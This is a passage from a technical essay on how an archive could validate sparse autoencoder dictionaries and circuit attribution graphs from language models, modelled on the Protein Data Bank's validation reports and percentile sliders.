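The test takes 26 minutes. It covers only spelling, so a dictionary could pass and still have gaps in its features for deception or medical advice. The test is also less well established for transcoders. The closest case researchers have examined is SAEs trained on the output of feed-forward blocks. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found no absorption in these SAEs, but warned that the test may not be suited to them.

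### Comparing a dictionary with a random one

Cryo-EM researchers learned from "Einstein from noise" how convincing a picture their methods could produce without a signal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a comparable test on SAEs. They used ordinary trained language models but prevented parts of the SAE from learning:

- A Frozen Decoder SAE has random feature directions that never change.
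- A Frozen Encoder SAE has fixed random weights for detecting each feature, and learns only the thresholds and directions.
- A Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

These are the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

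| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The Soft-Frozen version's explanations were almost as accurate as the fully trained SAE's (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current measures can't show whether features are meaningful.

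The second conclusion is well supported, but the word "match" is too strong. No single baseline comes close to fully trained SAEs on every metric. The Frozen Decoder comes close on probing but does badly on RAVEL, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. In tests across three layers and two language models, with three seeds each, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

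The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also only partly random. With Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 activations per token, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. A direction can therefore keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still reach 0.6 with a real feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's good results may partly reflect learning, so the Frozen Decoder is a cleaner control.

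The baselines also show what a worthless dictionary scores. On Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder SAE explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. Its RAVEL score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. RAVEL averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so a dictionary that changes nothing probably scores about 0.5. An archive that published the RAVEL score without the baseline score would mislead its readers.

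Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on a data-centre graphics card, so training three baselines for every deposit would take far more computing time than all the other tests together. The archive could instead train one set of baselines for each common combination of language model, layer, dictionary size and L0. Shared baselines would give a rougher comparison, since Korznikov and colleagues recommend training baselines with exactly the same data and settings as the SAE. The researchers also didn't test transcoders.

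### Artificial data with known features

None of these tests can measure how many of a language model's real features an SAE has found, because there is no list of those features. Researchers can measure this only with artificial activations, which they make by adding together feature directions they have chosen.

Korznikov and colleagues made activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is a severe test, with 32 features per dimension, but it shows that an SAE can fit activations fairly well while recovering only a small minority of the features.

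*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each SAE feature on how accurately it indicated the presence of its closest real feature, using F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. The best SAE design reached 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs had failed to separate fully.

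The Matching Pursuit SAE had the best fit but poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, its variance explained rose while its F1 fell. It had learned to improve its fit by using accidental overlaps between features, much as an overfitted atomic model fits noise.

The two groups disagree about Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs and found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same artificial data, including three of those five, and Matryoshka SAEs came last. The groups used different training settings and partly different measures, so the result evidently depends on more than the design.

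An archive couldn't run this kind of test on a deposited dictionary, because the dictionary was learned from a real language model. The test can only assess the method that produced the dictionary. A researcher can train an SAE on SynthSAEBench in 15 to 20 minutes on a fast graphics card, so the benchmark makes sense as a check for papers that introduce a new method.

### Whether another training run finds the same features

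If a feature is a property of the language model rather than of one SAE's training run, a second SAE trained on that model should learn it too. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both the features' directions and the weights that detect them had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

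The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in another SAE responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. Each run evidently missed some features that people would find meaningful.

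Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs with different starting points may end up with different features because most feature directions stay close to where they started. In one SAE they examined, variance explained reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against a final 0.86, and most feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points. The shared features can't have stayed near their starting points, since two random directions would almost never be that similar.

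A reply by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, makes the disagreement look less serious. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the language model's predictions. The unstable ones contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In an artificial example, groups of unstable features covered the same small region of activation space in every run but divided it into different features each time.

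Researchers can also increase the agreement. Paulo and Belrose found more shared features after longer training, in smaller dictionaries, and in older SAE designs that penalise the total strength of the active features. They also mention a method that trains two SAEs together to align their features. That may produce better features, but the agreement is no longer independent evidence for them. An archive also can't infer agreement from good scores on other tests, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

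Gerasimov and colleagues' measure would suit an archive because it applies to single features. Each feature could carry a stability score, much as each amino acid in a PDB entry has its own measure of fit. The measure requires at least one more training run, which is too much to demand for every dictionary in a large suite. Depositors could instead retrain one dictionary per suite, as Google DeepMind did at several layers for Gemma Scope 2. The archive would also need to know the seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, which could make features in neighbouring layers look more alike than they would in independent runs.

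### What could replace chemistry

For a dictionary, the nearest equivalent of known bond lengths is a set of concepts that researchers have established without using an SAE. The absorption test uses first letters, and sparse probing uses languages and professions. Board games provide a better reference because the position of every piece is known exactly. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. A test against known facts therefore distinguished trained models from random ones, which explanation scores often failed to do. Heap and colleagues caution that board games are very different from language.

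Protein language models are the most instructive case. They learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and researchers can train SAEs on their activations in the usual way. Biologists have spent decades labelling the parts of proteins by shape and function. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) compared 10,240 features with more than 20 sources of such labels. They also compared the three-dimensional shapes of the protein regions where each feature was active.

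The second comparison matters when a feature conflicts with a database. If a feature for a particular fold is active on a protein without that label, either the feature is wrong or the label is missing. If the protein's shape matches the fold, that is evidence that the label is missing. Silberg and colleagues identified at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a database that classifies proteins by shape. An archive that treated existing labels as definitive would have counted these cases as errors in the features, the same mistake as rejecting the strained valine in annexin.

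They also found 615 features, 6% of the dictionary, that picked out consistent shapes in proteins with no labels. The other features aren't necessarily bad, since they may represent something other than a shape, but even here independent knowledge confirmed only a small part of the dictionary by this test. A match also shows only that a feature tracks something real in proteins; showing that the protein language model uses the feature requires an intervention.

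Nothing as thorough as these databases exists for ordinary language. An archive could compile lists of items such as grammatical categories, places and programming languages, and report which features match them. A match would count in a feature's favour, but the lack of one would be very weak evidence against it, because a language model surely represents many things that nobody has listed.

### Which checks are ready

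| Check | What an archive should do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, L0, loss recovered, dead features | Run on every deposit | Fast and repeatable |
| Explanation scores, with token entropy | Run on a random sample of features in every deposit | Affordable, if the judge never changes |
| sae-probes | Run on every SAE | The most reliable of the task-based tests |
| Absorption | Run on selected SAEs | Covers only spelling, and is uncertain for transcoders |
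| RAVEL | Run on selected SAEs, with a random baseline | Slow, and a useless dictionary can score about 0.5 |
| Random baselines | Train once for each common configuration | About 12 hours of training each |
| Stability across seeds | Ask for one repeat per suite | Needs another training run |
| SCR and TPP | Leave out | Can score better dictionaries lower |
| Unlearning | Leave out for now | Works only if the language model knows the subject well |
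| Comparison with a full list of expected features | Not possible | No such list exists |

Transcoders would get fewer checks than SAEs at first, because researchers developed most of the task-based tests for SAEs. The fit measures and explanation scores work for transcoders with small changes.

Few of these results would justify refusing a deposit. If variance explained is below 0 or far from the value the depositor reported, the archive has probably received the wrong file or settings and should ask for a correction before going further. But it should accept an entry with a low explanation or probing score and publish the score, because the low score may come from a difficult layer, an unusual language model or a new kind of dictionary that the tests weren't built for.

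## Checking a circuit graph

An attribution graph takes its features from transcoders, so faults in the transcoders carry over into the graph. Even a graph built on good transcoders can misrepresent how a language model produced an answer. Software can run some checks for this almost instantly, using only the graph. Other checks require the language model, because they involve changing features and measuring the effect on the output.

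### How software builds the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind Anthropic's library. For a given prompt, the software:

1. replaces each feed-forward block with transcoder features that predict its output, which gives a "replacement model"
2. measures what the features miss at each layer and token, and adds it back as a fixed amount, which becomes an error node
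3. freezes the attention pattern and the scaling factors
4. computes the direct effect of every node on every later one
5. prunes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in these transcoders takes the activations at one layer as input and contributes to the output of that layer's block and every later block. The library also accepts per-layer transcoders, which each predict the output of only one block and take less compute to train.

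The second step is necessary because transcoders alone aren't very accurate. Anthropic's largest set of transcoders for an 18-layer research model produced the same next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts, although the test left out the easiest tokens.

In the fourth step, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. If a Texas feature has an activation of 5 and its weight into a "say Austin" feature is 0.4, the edge between them is 2. The software also needs an output to trace back from. By default, Hanna and colleagues use the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer account for 95% of the probability.

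With the errors added back, the replacement model's output exactly matches the language model's on that prompt. An archive can't treat this match as evidence for the graph, because the outputs would still match if the transcoders were very poor and the error nodes larger.

### Two scores from the graph alone

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes with two scores, replacement and completeness. Both start from each node's influence on the output. The software takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence along all paths is

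B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on, and I is the identity matrix. The following made-up graph for the Dallas prompt has one token, two features, one error node and one output.

| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Texas feature | "Dallas" token 100% |
| "Say Austin" feature | Texas feature 75%, error node 25% |
| Output "Austin" | "Say Austin" feature 60%, Texas feature 20%, error node 20% |

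The "say Austin" feature has an influence of 0.60 on the output. The Texas feature has an influence of 0.20 directly and 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 through "say Austin", or 0.65 in total. The "Dallas" token also has 0.65, because it supplies all of the Texas feature's input. The error node has 0.20 directly and 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 through "say Austin", or 0.35 in total.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output through features. Here it is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35) = 0.65.

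The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For every node with inputs, it takes the share that doesn't come from error nodes, and averages these shares in proportion to each node's influence. The output itself has a weight of 1:

completeness = (1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 1) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.65) = 0.84

Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit. A path that picks up an error at its last step still counts for the steps before it.

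The difference between the scores depends heavily on the kind of transcoder. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the language model completes with "telephone", a graph from cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was 0.78 but replacement was 0.37. Replacement is probably lower because per-layer graphs have longer paths, with more steps where errors can enter. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

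Longer text may also raise the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports that both scores rose with conversation length across 300 conversations, for reasons that remain unclear. An archive should therefore compare a graph only with others that use the same kind of transcoder and a prompt of similar length.

A depositor can inflate both scores if the archive computes them from the uploaded file. If someone deletes the error node from the toy graph, the software rescales the remaining edges to add up to 1, and both scores become perfect. Neuronpedia's upload rules would accept the edited file. The archive should rebuild the graph from the prompt, the language model and the transcoders, for the same reason the wwPDB recalculates R.

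Even honestly reported scores catch only some of the ways a graph can fail. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph should score low. In another, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the language model had picked out 1945. That step happened in the attention pattern, which the method freezes. The graph has no error node for the missing step, so the scores can't reveal it.

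Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, which matters when an answer depends on one feature suppressing another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about a familiar person, a researcher has to add the suppressed features to the graph by hand.

### What pruning hides

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Hanna and colleagues' software defaults to a node threshold of 0.8 and an edge threshold of 0.98. Ameisen and colleagues use the same thresholds and call them arbitrary.

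They give these figures for one prompt, in which the language model completes an acronym. Removed nodes count as errors in the completeness score.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The 27-node version is simple enough to follow in a few minutes, but it leaves much more of the computation unexplained than the 236-node version does.

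Researchers usually simplify the graph further by picking out the nodes they find interesting and grouping similar ones. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these selections, because they often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. Neuronpedia does score them, but according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), its completeness score counts only edges from the grouped features. One entry could therefore have three quite different completeness scores, for the full graph, the pruned graph and the selection. The archive should publish all three and label them clearly.

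A standard threshold wouldn't make graphs equally detailed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, found that an 80% threshold kept a smaller share of the features that process the image than of the features that process the text. Influence on the image side was concentrated in fewer features.

### Changing features in the language model

An edge from a Texas feature to "Austin" implies that weakening the Texas feature should make "Austin" less likely. Researchers test this by changing the feature's activation and running the rest of the language model. For example, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the start of a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, which the model normally continued in Spanish. When they set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original values, the model continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

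The results often match the graph in outline but not in detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had taken the last digit from 9 + 9 and kept the tens digit. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92, from 6 + 6.

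They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, switching off every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measuring how much the later features changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. That is good evidence that the graphs are informative, but some of the agreement may be automatic. If the attention pattern stays frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from fixed weights, so an experiment will almost always confirm it. Checking whether effects carry through an intermediate feature to later features and the output is a stronger test.

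Those longer chains are less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of making the same change in the language model and in the replacement model with its errors added back. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore be right about neighbouring steps but wrong about the whole chain.

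Depositors also have much freedom in running these experiments. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. In the graph for another acronym, reversing one feature had little effect, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear effect. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. These are reasonable ways to explore a graph, but a depositor who tries enough combinations may eventually find one that works.

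The Dallas test has a different weakness. Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and amplified the California features in the same run, at layers 16 to 21. Amplifying the California features tenfold might have been enough to produce "Sacramento" even if the Texas features had played little part in "Austin". An archive should run the two interventions separately, because suppressing only the Texas features tests the graph more directly.

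The archive should also fix the strengths and layers of the changes in advance, and make equally strong changes to randomly chosen features. If those disrupt the answer just as much, the experiment provides little evidence about the features in the graph. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) includes this kind of control when it changes nodes one at a time, comparing its selected nodes with randomly drawn ones.

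### Why faithfulness scores need a fixed recipe

Earlier researchers studied circuits made of larger parts, such as whole attention heads, and looked for one circuit that explained a task across many prompts. They tested a circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how well the language model still did the task. Disabling a component is called ablation, and there are several ways to do it.

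In 2024 Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that the resulting faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices, according to *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026). For example, a component outside the circuit might always output 5 on the task's prompts, and later components might rely on that. Replacing its output with 0 would break the language model and give the circuit a bad score, while replacing it with the output from another prompt would put 5 back and give the same circuit a good score. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* makes the same point about constant components.

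Researchers responded partly by standardising the tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five language models. In one track, entrants identify the components and connections that matter most for a task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, the track's score combines faithfulness at many circuit sizes, so entrants can't benefit from choosing only their best size. Methods that estimate effects from gradients and methods that learn which parts to switch off did best. Competitors then improved their results by combining methods and by discarding components whose effects were unstable.

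The other track tests methods for finding where a language model represents a known variable. A method trained on labelled examples did best, and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. This gives some reason to doubt that a graph's feature labels match the variables the language model itself uses.

The benchmark assesses methods, so an archive couldn't use it to validate an individual graph. The archive could report how the method behind a graph performed on the benchmark, much as a crystallographer might want to know which refinement program produced a structure. The lesson from 2024 applies more directly, which is that every faithfulness score in the archive should come from the same published procedure, with the ablation method stated next to the score.

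### Different circuits for the same behaviour

A standard procedure can't guarantee a unique circuit. If a language model computes the same thing in two places and either copy is enough, a circuit containing just one of them will reproduce the output, whichever one it is. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations were unique in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. In every case, several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

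Circuits in real language models also change with the data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly searched for circuits on resampled sets of prompts. They compared the results using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, and found an average of 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only above 0.8, which for two circuits of 100 edges means sharing about 89.

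Mahale also varied the analyst's choices. GPT-2 Small's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement, like one a company might file with a regulator, about which layers were responsible and how widely the computation was spread. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

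The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, but this figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10 edges can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%, and nearly a fifth of all pairs had those two sizes. Mahale also makes a fairer comparison, using circuits of the same size and statements that mention only the layers. These statements differed 27.1% of the time, against 38.2% for random circuits. A rate of 27.1% is still too high for a filing that a regulator has to rely on, although it comes from one small language model and one task.

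Some of the instability comes from the search methods and may be fixable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds more consistent circuits on resampled data, without making them noticeably less faithful. The paper also reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so mixing templates may have made earlier results look less stable than they were.

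These figures don't transfer directly to attribution graphs. An attribution graph covers one prompt, so there is no set of prompts to resample, and the software computes its edges exactly. Running the software twice with the same settings should give the same graph, apart from rounding. But the choice of transcoders can change the graph a great deal. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two kinds. Per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while cross-layer transcoders merged them all into features at the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but the per-layer graph is closer to what happens if the language model does build up the signal step by step.

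An archive can test for this when a model has more than one set of transcoders. Hanna and colleagues list three sets for Gemma-2-2B, one per-layer and two cross-layer. The archive could trace each prompt with all three and report whether the main groups of features appear every time. It would have to match features by what they respond to, since feature 500 in one transcoder is unrelated to feature 500 in another.

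### From one prompt to a general claim

People usually want to explain a general behavior, such as how a language model works out state capitals or why it refuses a certain kind of request. A graph of one prompt is weak evidence for such an explanation, because a different wording may produce a different graph.

*Query Circuits* (2025) compared the circuit for one prompt with circuits for paraphrases of it and for the whole task, each limited to 500 edges. Only 66 edges appeared in all of them. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one for the original prompt, so tracing only that prompt would have missed them.

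The results in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers circuits for rating text on qualities such as grammaticality, are more encouraging. In one case, the circuits found before and after rewording the instructions shared 74.9% of their edges. Circuits found from two halves of the original prompts shared only 65–70%, and random circuits shared under 5%. The rewording therefore made no more difference than ordinary sampling. This comparison is a good model for an archive, because readers can't interpret an overlap of 70% without knowing how much overlap to expect when the instructions haven't changed.

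*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in graphs that trace a concept such as toxicity or sentiment. Across 100 prompts per concept, the outer parts of the graphs differed, but a core set of features recurred. The core was weaker for reasoning, which involves more varied features.

Counting only identical features can understate the agreement between circuit graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, because the dictionary had split "say 'during'" into several narrower features. An archive should therefore compare groups of similar features as well as individual ones, although somebody has to decide which features belong together.

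The crystallographers' 1989 policy called for more data when a paper made a more detailed claim. An archive of graphs could apply the same principle by limiting the claims in each entry to those the tests support.

| What the entry may claim | What the archive needs |
|---|---|
| These transcoders give this graph for this prompt | A successful rebuild |
| The answer to this prompt depends on these features | Changing them has the expected effect, and changing random features doesn't |
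| The language model usually answers such questions this way | The same groups of features recur, and pass the same test, across paraphrases and related prompts |

For the Dallas graph, related prompts would include the Oakland prompt and prompts about cities in other states. The features for "capital" and "state" should recur, while features for the other states should replace the Texas features. The published graph has some support for the second claim and very little for the third.

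### An order for the checks

The archive could run the cheap checks first and stop when one fails:

1. Rebuild the graph from the deposited record and compare it with the uploaded file.
2. Compute replacement and completeness for the full graph, the pruned graph and any selection.
3. Switch off the most influential features one at a time, do the same to random features, and compare the effects with the graph.
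4. Repeat the depositor's own interventions, with each group of features changed separately.
5. Rebuild the graph with other transcoders, if they exist.
6. Rebuild it for about ten paraphrases and several related prompts, and repeat the third check on each.
7. Judge whether the important step happened in the attention pattern.

Software could run the first four checks unattended. Lin reports that Neuronpedia generates a graph for Gemma-2-2B in a few seconds. For a pruned graph of 55 nodes, the third check needs at most 55 short runs of the language model, plus the random controls. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger language models, so the equipment is affordable.

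The fifth and sixth checks need some supervision. A language model can write the paraphrases, and software can discard any that change the answer, but a person should check a sample to confirm that the meaning is unchanged. A person should also review how the software groups the features, since an overly broad grouping could make any two graphs look alike.

The seventh needs an expert, at least for now. Software could help by repeating the third check with the attention pattern free to change. A large difference between the two results would suggest that attention matters, though a small one wouldn't rule it out.

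For a closed language model, an outside archive could do only the second check, and it would have to trust that the uploaded graph still had all its error nodes. For an open model, it could run the first four checks on every deposit and save the rest for depositors who want to make the general claim. Most graphs people make on Neuronpedia are probably quick explorations of a single prompt, and the first claim is enough for those.

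## Showing readers the quality of each entry

Checking a single structure or dictionary produces dozens of numbers, and few readers know which values are good. A biologist choosing between two structures of an enzyme may never have heard of Rfree. The PDB therefore compares each entry with the rest of the archive in a standard summary near the front of its validation report.

### The first page of a validation report

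The design came from a group of experts that the wwPDB convened in 2008. The group published its recommendations in *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* (Read, Adams and colleagues, 2011). It wanted readers to be able to use the results without understanding every test, so it proposed showing the main scores as percentile ranks. In the current reports, an entry's percentile rank on a measure is the percentage of entries that score the same or worse.

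For an X-ray structure, the summary shows a slider for each measure, with red at the left end for poor ranks and blue at the right for good ones. According to wwPDB's guide, a black box marks the entry's rank among all X-ray structures, and a white box marks its rank among those of similar resolution. The software treats resolutions as similar if they fall within the narrowest range that contains at least 1,000 entries.

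A structure at 3.5 Å might rank near the bottom of the archive (the black box) but well above others at that resolution (the white box). A biologist who needs exact atomic positions should go by the black box and choose another structure, while a referee judging how well the researchers used their data should go by the white one.

For proteins, the sliders cover Rfree, clashes, backbone angles, side chains and the share of amino acids that fit the electron density poorly. The wwPDB chose these measures because refinement doesn't usually optimise them directly, the way it does bond lengths. Seeing them side by side also helps because, as Gore and colleagues point out, an excellent fit combined with many Ramachandran outliers can be a sign of overfitting.

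The sliders can show differences in quality between entries that look alike on the traditional measures. *Worldwide Protein Data Bank validation information* (Smart, Horský and colleagues, 2018) compares two structures of the same enzyme. Both have a resolution of 1.8 Å and an Rfree of 0.20, and their R values are 0.18 and 0.17, but they differ considerably in backbone angles, clashes and local fit.

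Below the sliders, each chain has a coloured bar. The green part shows the share of amino acids with no geometric problems, yellow the share with one kind of problem, orange two kinds, and red three or more. Grey stands for amino acids that were in the sample but are missing from the atomic model. Later in the report, a strip applies the same colours to individual amino acids in order along the chain, with a red dot above any that fit the density poorly, so a reader interested in one binding site can go straight to it. The sliders also appear on each entry's web page, and RCSB PDB's *Access Structure Quality Metrics* describes a viewer that colours the three-dimensional structure by quality.

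Some problems are either present or absent, so a rank makes no sense for them. Read and colleagues proposed two labels for these. A "concern" is a possible error that the depositor could fix, such as a wrong X-ray wavelength. An "unusual feature" is something outside the depositor's control, such as a twinned crystal. They also wanted depositors to be able to attach a comment to a concern.

### Recalculating every report

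Ranks go out of date as the archive grows, so the wwPDB recalculates all its reports about once a year. Read and colleagues foresaw that the ranks of older structures would fall as newer ones improved, which can unsettle a depositor whose files haven't changed. Gore and colleagues found that most entries' ranks change only modestly from one year to the next.

Recalculating the reports also adds new measures to old entries. In October 2025 the wwPDB introduced a Q-score slider for cryo-EM, with two ranks, like the other sliders. At first it appeared only on newly released entries. In April 2026 the wwPDB recalculated every report against the archive as it stood on 31 December 2025, and included new Q-score percentiles.

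The same update corrected a software error, according to wwPDB's *Updated Validation Reports for Released PDB and EMDB Entries*. The company Global Phasing had noticed that the software found too few comparison molecules for common chemical groups such as adenine, one of the building blocks of DNA, which made some diagrams of ligand geometry wrong. The wwPDB fixed the software and kept a snapshot of the old reports, so anyone can look up what an entry's report contained before the fix.

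A quality measure can itself be flawed. wwPDB's 2018 guide flagged a ligand if it fit much worse than the amino acids around it. If those amino acids all fit almost equally well, even a small difference could trigger the flag. The rule flagged 34% of the ligands it could assess. Smart, Horský and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of ligands in macromolecular structures determined by X-ray crystallography*, found that it produced many false alarms and missed many bad fits. The current guide flags ligands with an RSR above 0.3 and a correlation below 0.8. Measures of dictionary quality are less settled than this one was, so an interpretability archive should expect to replace some of them and should be able to do so on every page at once.

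### Journals that require the report

Read and colleagues also wanted referees to see a report before publication. A 2007 suggestion by George Sheldrick on a crystallographers' bulletin board inspired the idea. In April 2026 the wwPDB listed *Nature*, *eLife*, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, the *Journal of Immunology*, *Angewandte Chemie* and the journals of the IUCr and FEBS as requiring a report. Gore and colleagues gave much the same list in 2017, so the requirement seems to have spread slowly since.

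The wwPDB wants journals to ask for the official report, because nobody at the archive has checked the files behind a preliminary one. A machine-learning conference could likewise require an official report for any paper that offers a dictionary for reuse, and the interpretability repository could remove the authors' names from the reviewers' copy.

### Whether publishing the scores helped

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2017) compared X-ray structures deposited in 2012 and 2013 with those deposited in 2014 and 2015, after the new reporting system came in. The later structures had fewer clashes, better side chains and a better local fit to the electron density. The improvement was largely independent of resolution and molecule size, so a shift towards easier proteins probably doesn't explain it. The ligands showed no significant improvement.

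Most of these researchers had also worked on the wwPDB's validation system, so they were partly assessing their own work. A bigger problem is that a before-and-after comparison has no control group. If structures were already improving each year, those from 2014 and 2015 would have been better than earlier ones even without the new reports. Smart and colleagues examined the longer record and found that the improvements looked like a continuation of existing trends. For example, the median share of amino acids with a poor local fit rose from below 2% before 1997 to around 4% in 2007, then gradually fell to about 3%, a decline that began years before the new reports. A change in the rate of improvement when the reports were introduced would be better evidence that they helped.

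Crystallographers apparently started fixing clashes between atoms once they could measure them with MolProbity, the program behind the wwPDB's clashscore. Chen, Arendall and colleagues (2009), in *MolProbity*, plotted clashscores for structures in a middle range of resolution before and after the program became available in late 2002. The average was flat before then, even while backbone angles and side chains were improving, and fell afterwards. Chen and colleagues built MolProbity, so they had an interest in this result, but general progress in refinement can't easily explain the change of direction. However, crystallographers got the score while they were still working on the structure, so this isn't direct evidence that publishing scores helps.

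The result for ligands has more than one possible explanation. Ligands had no slider, and the preliminary report contained less about them, so authors may have improved only what the reports made prominent. But crystallographers also had much better refinement tools for proteins than for ligands, which could have produced the same pattern even without the reports. The reports probably contributed, but we can't tell from these comparisons how much.

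### Improving the score without improving the structure

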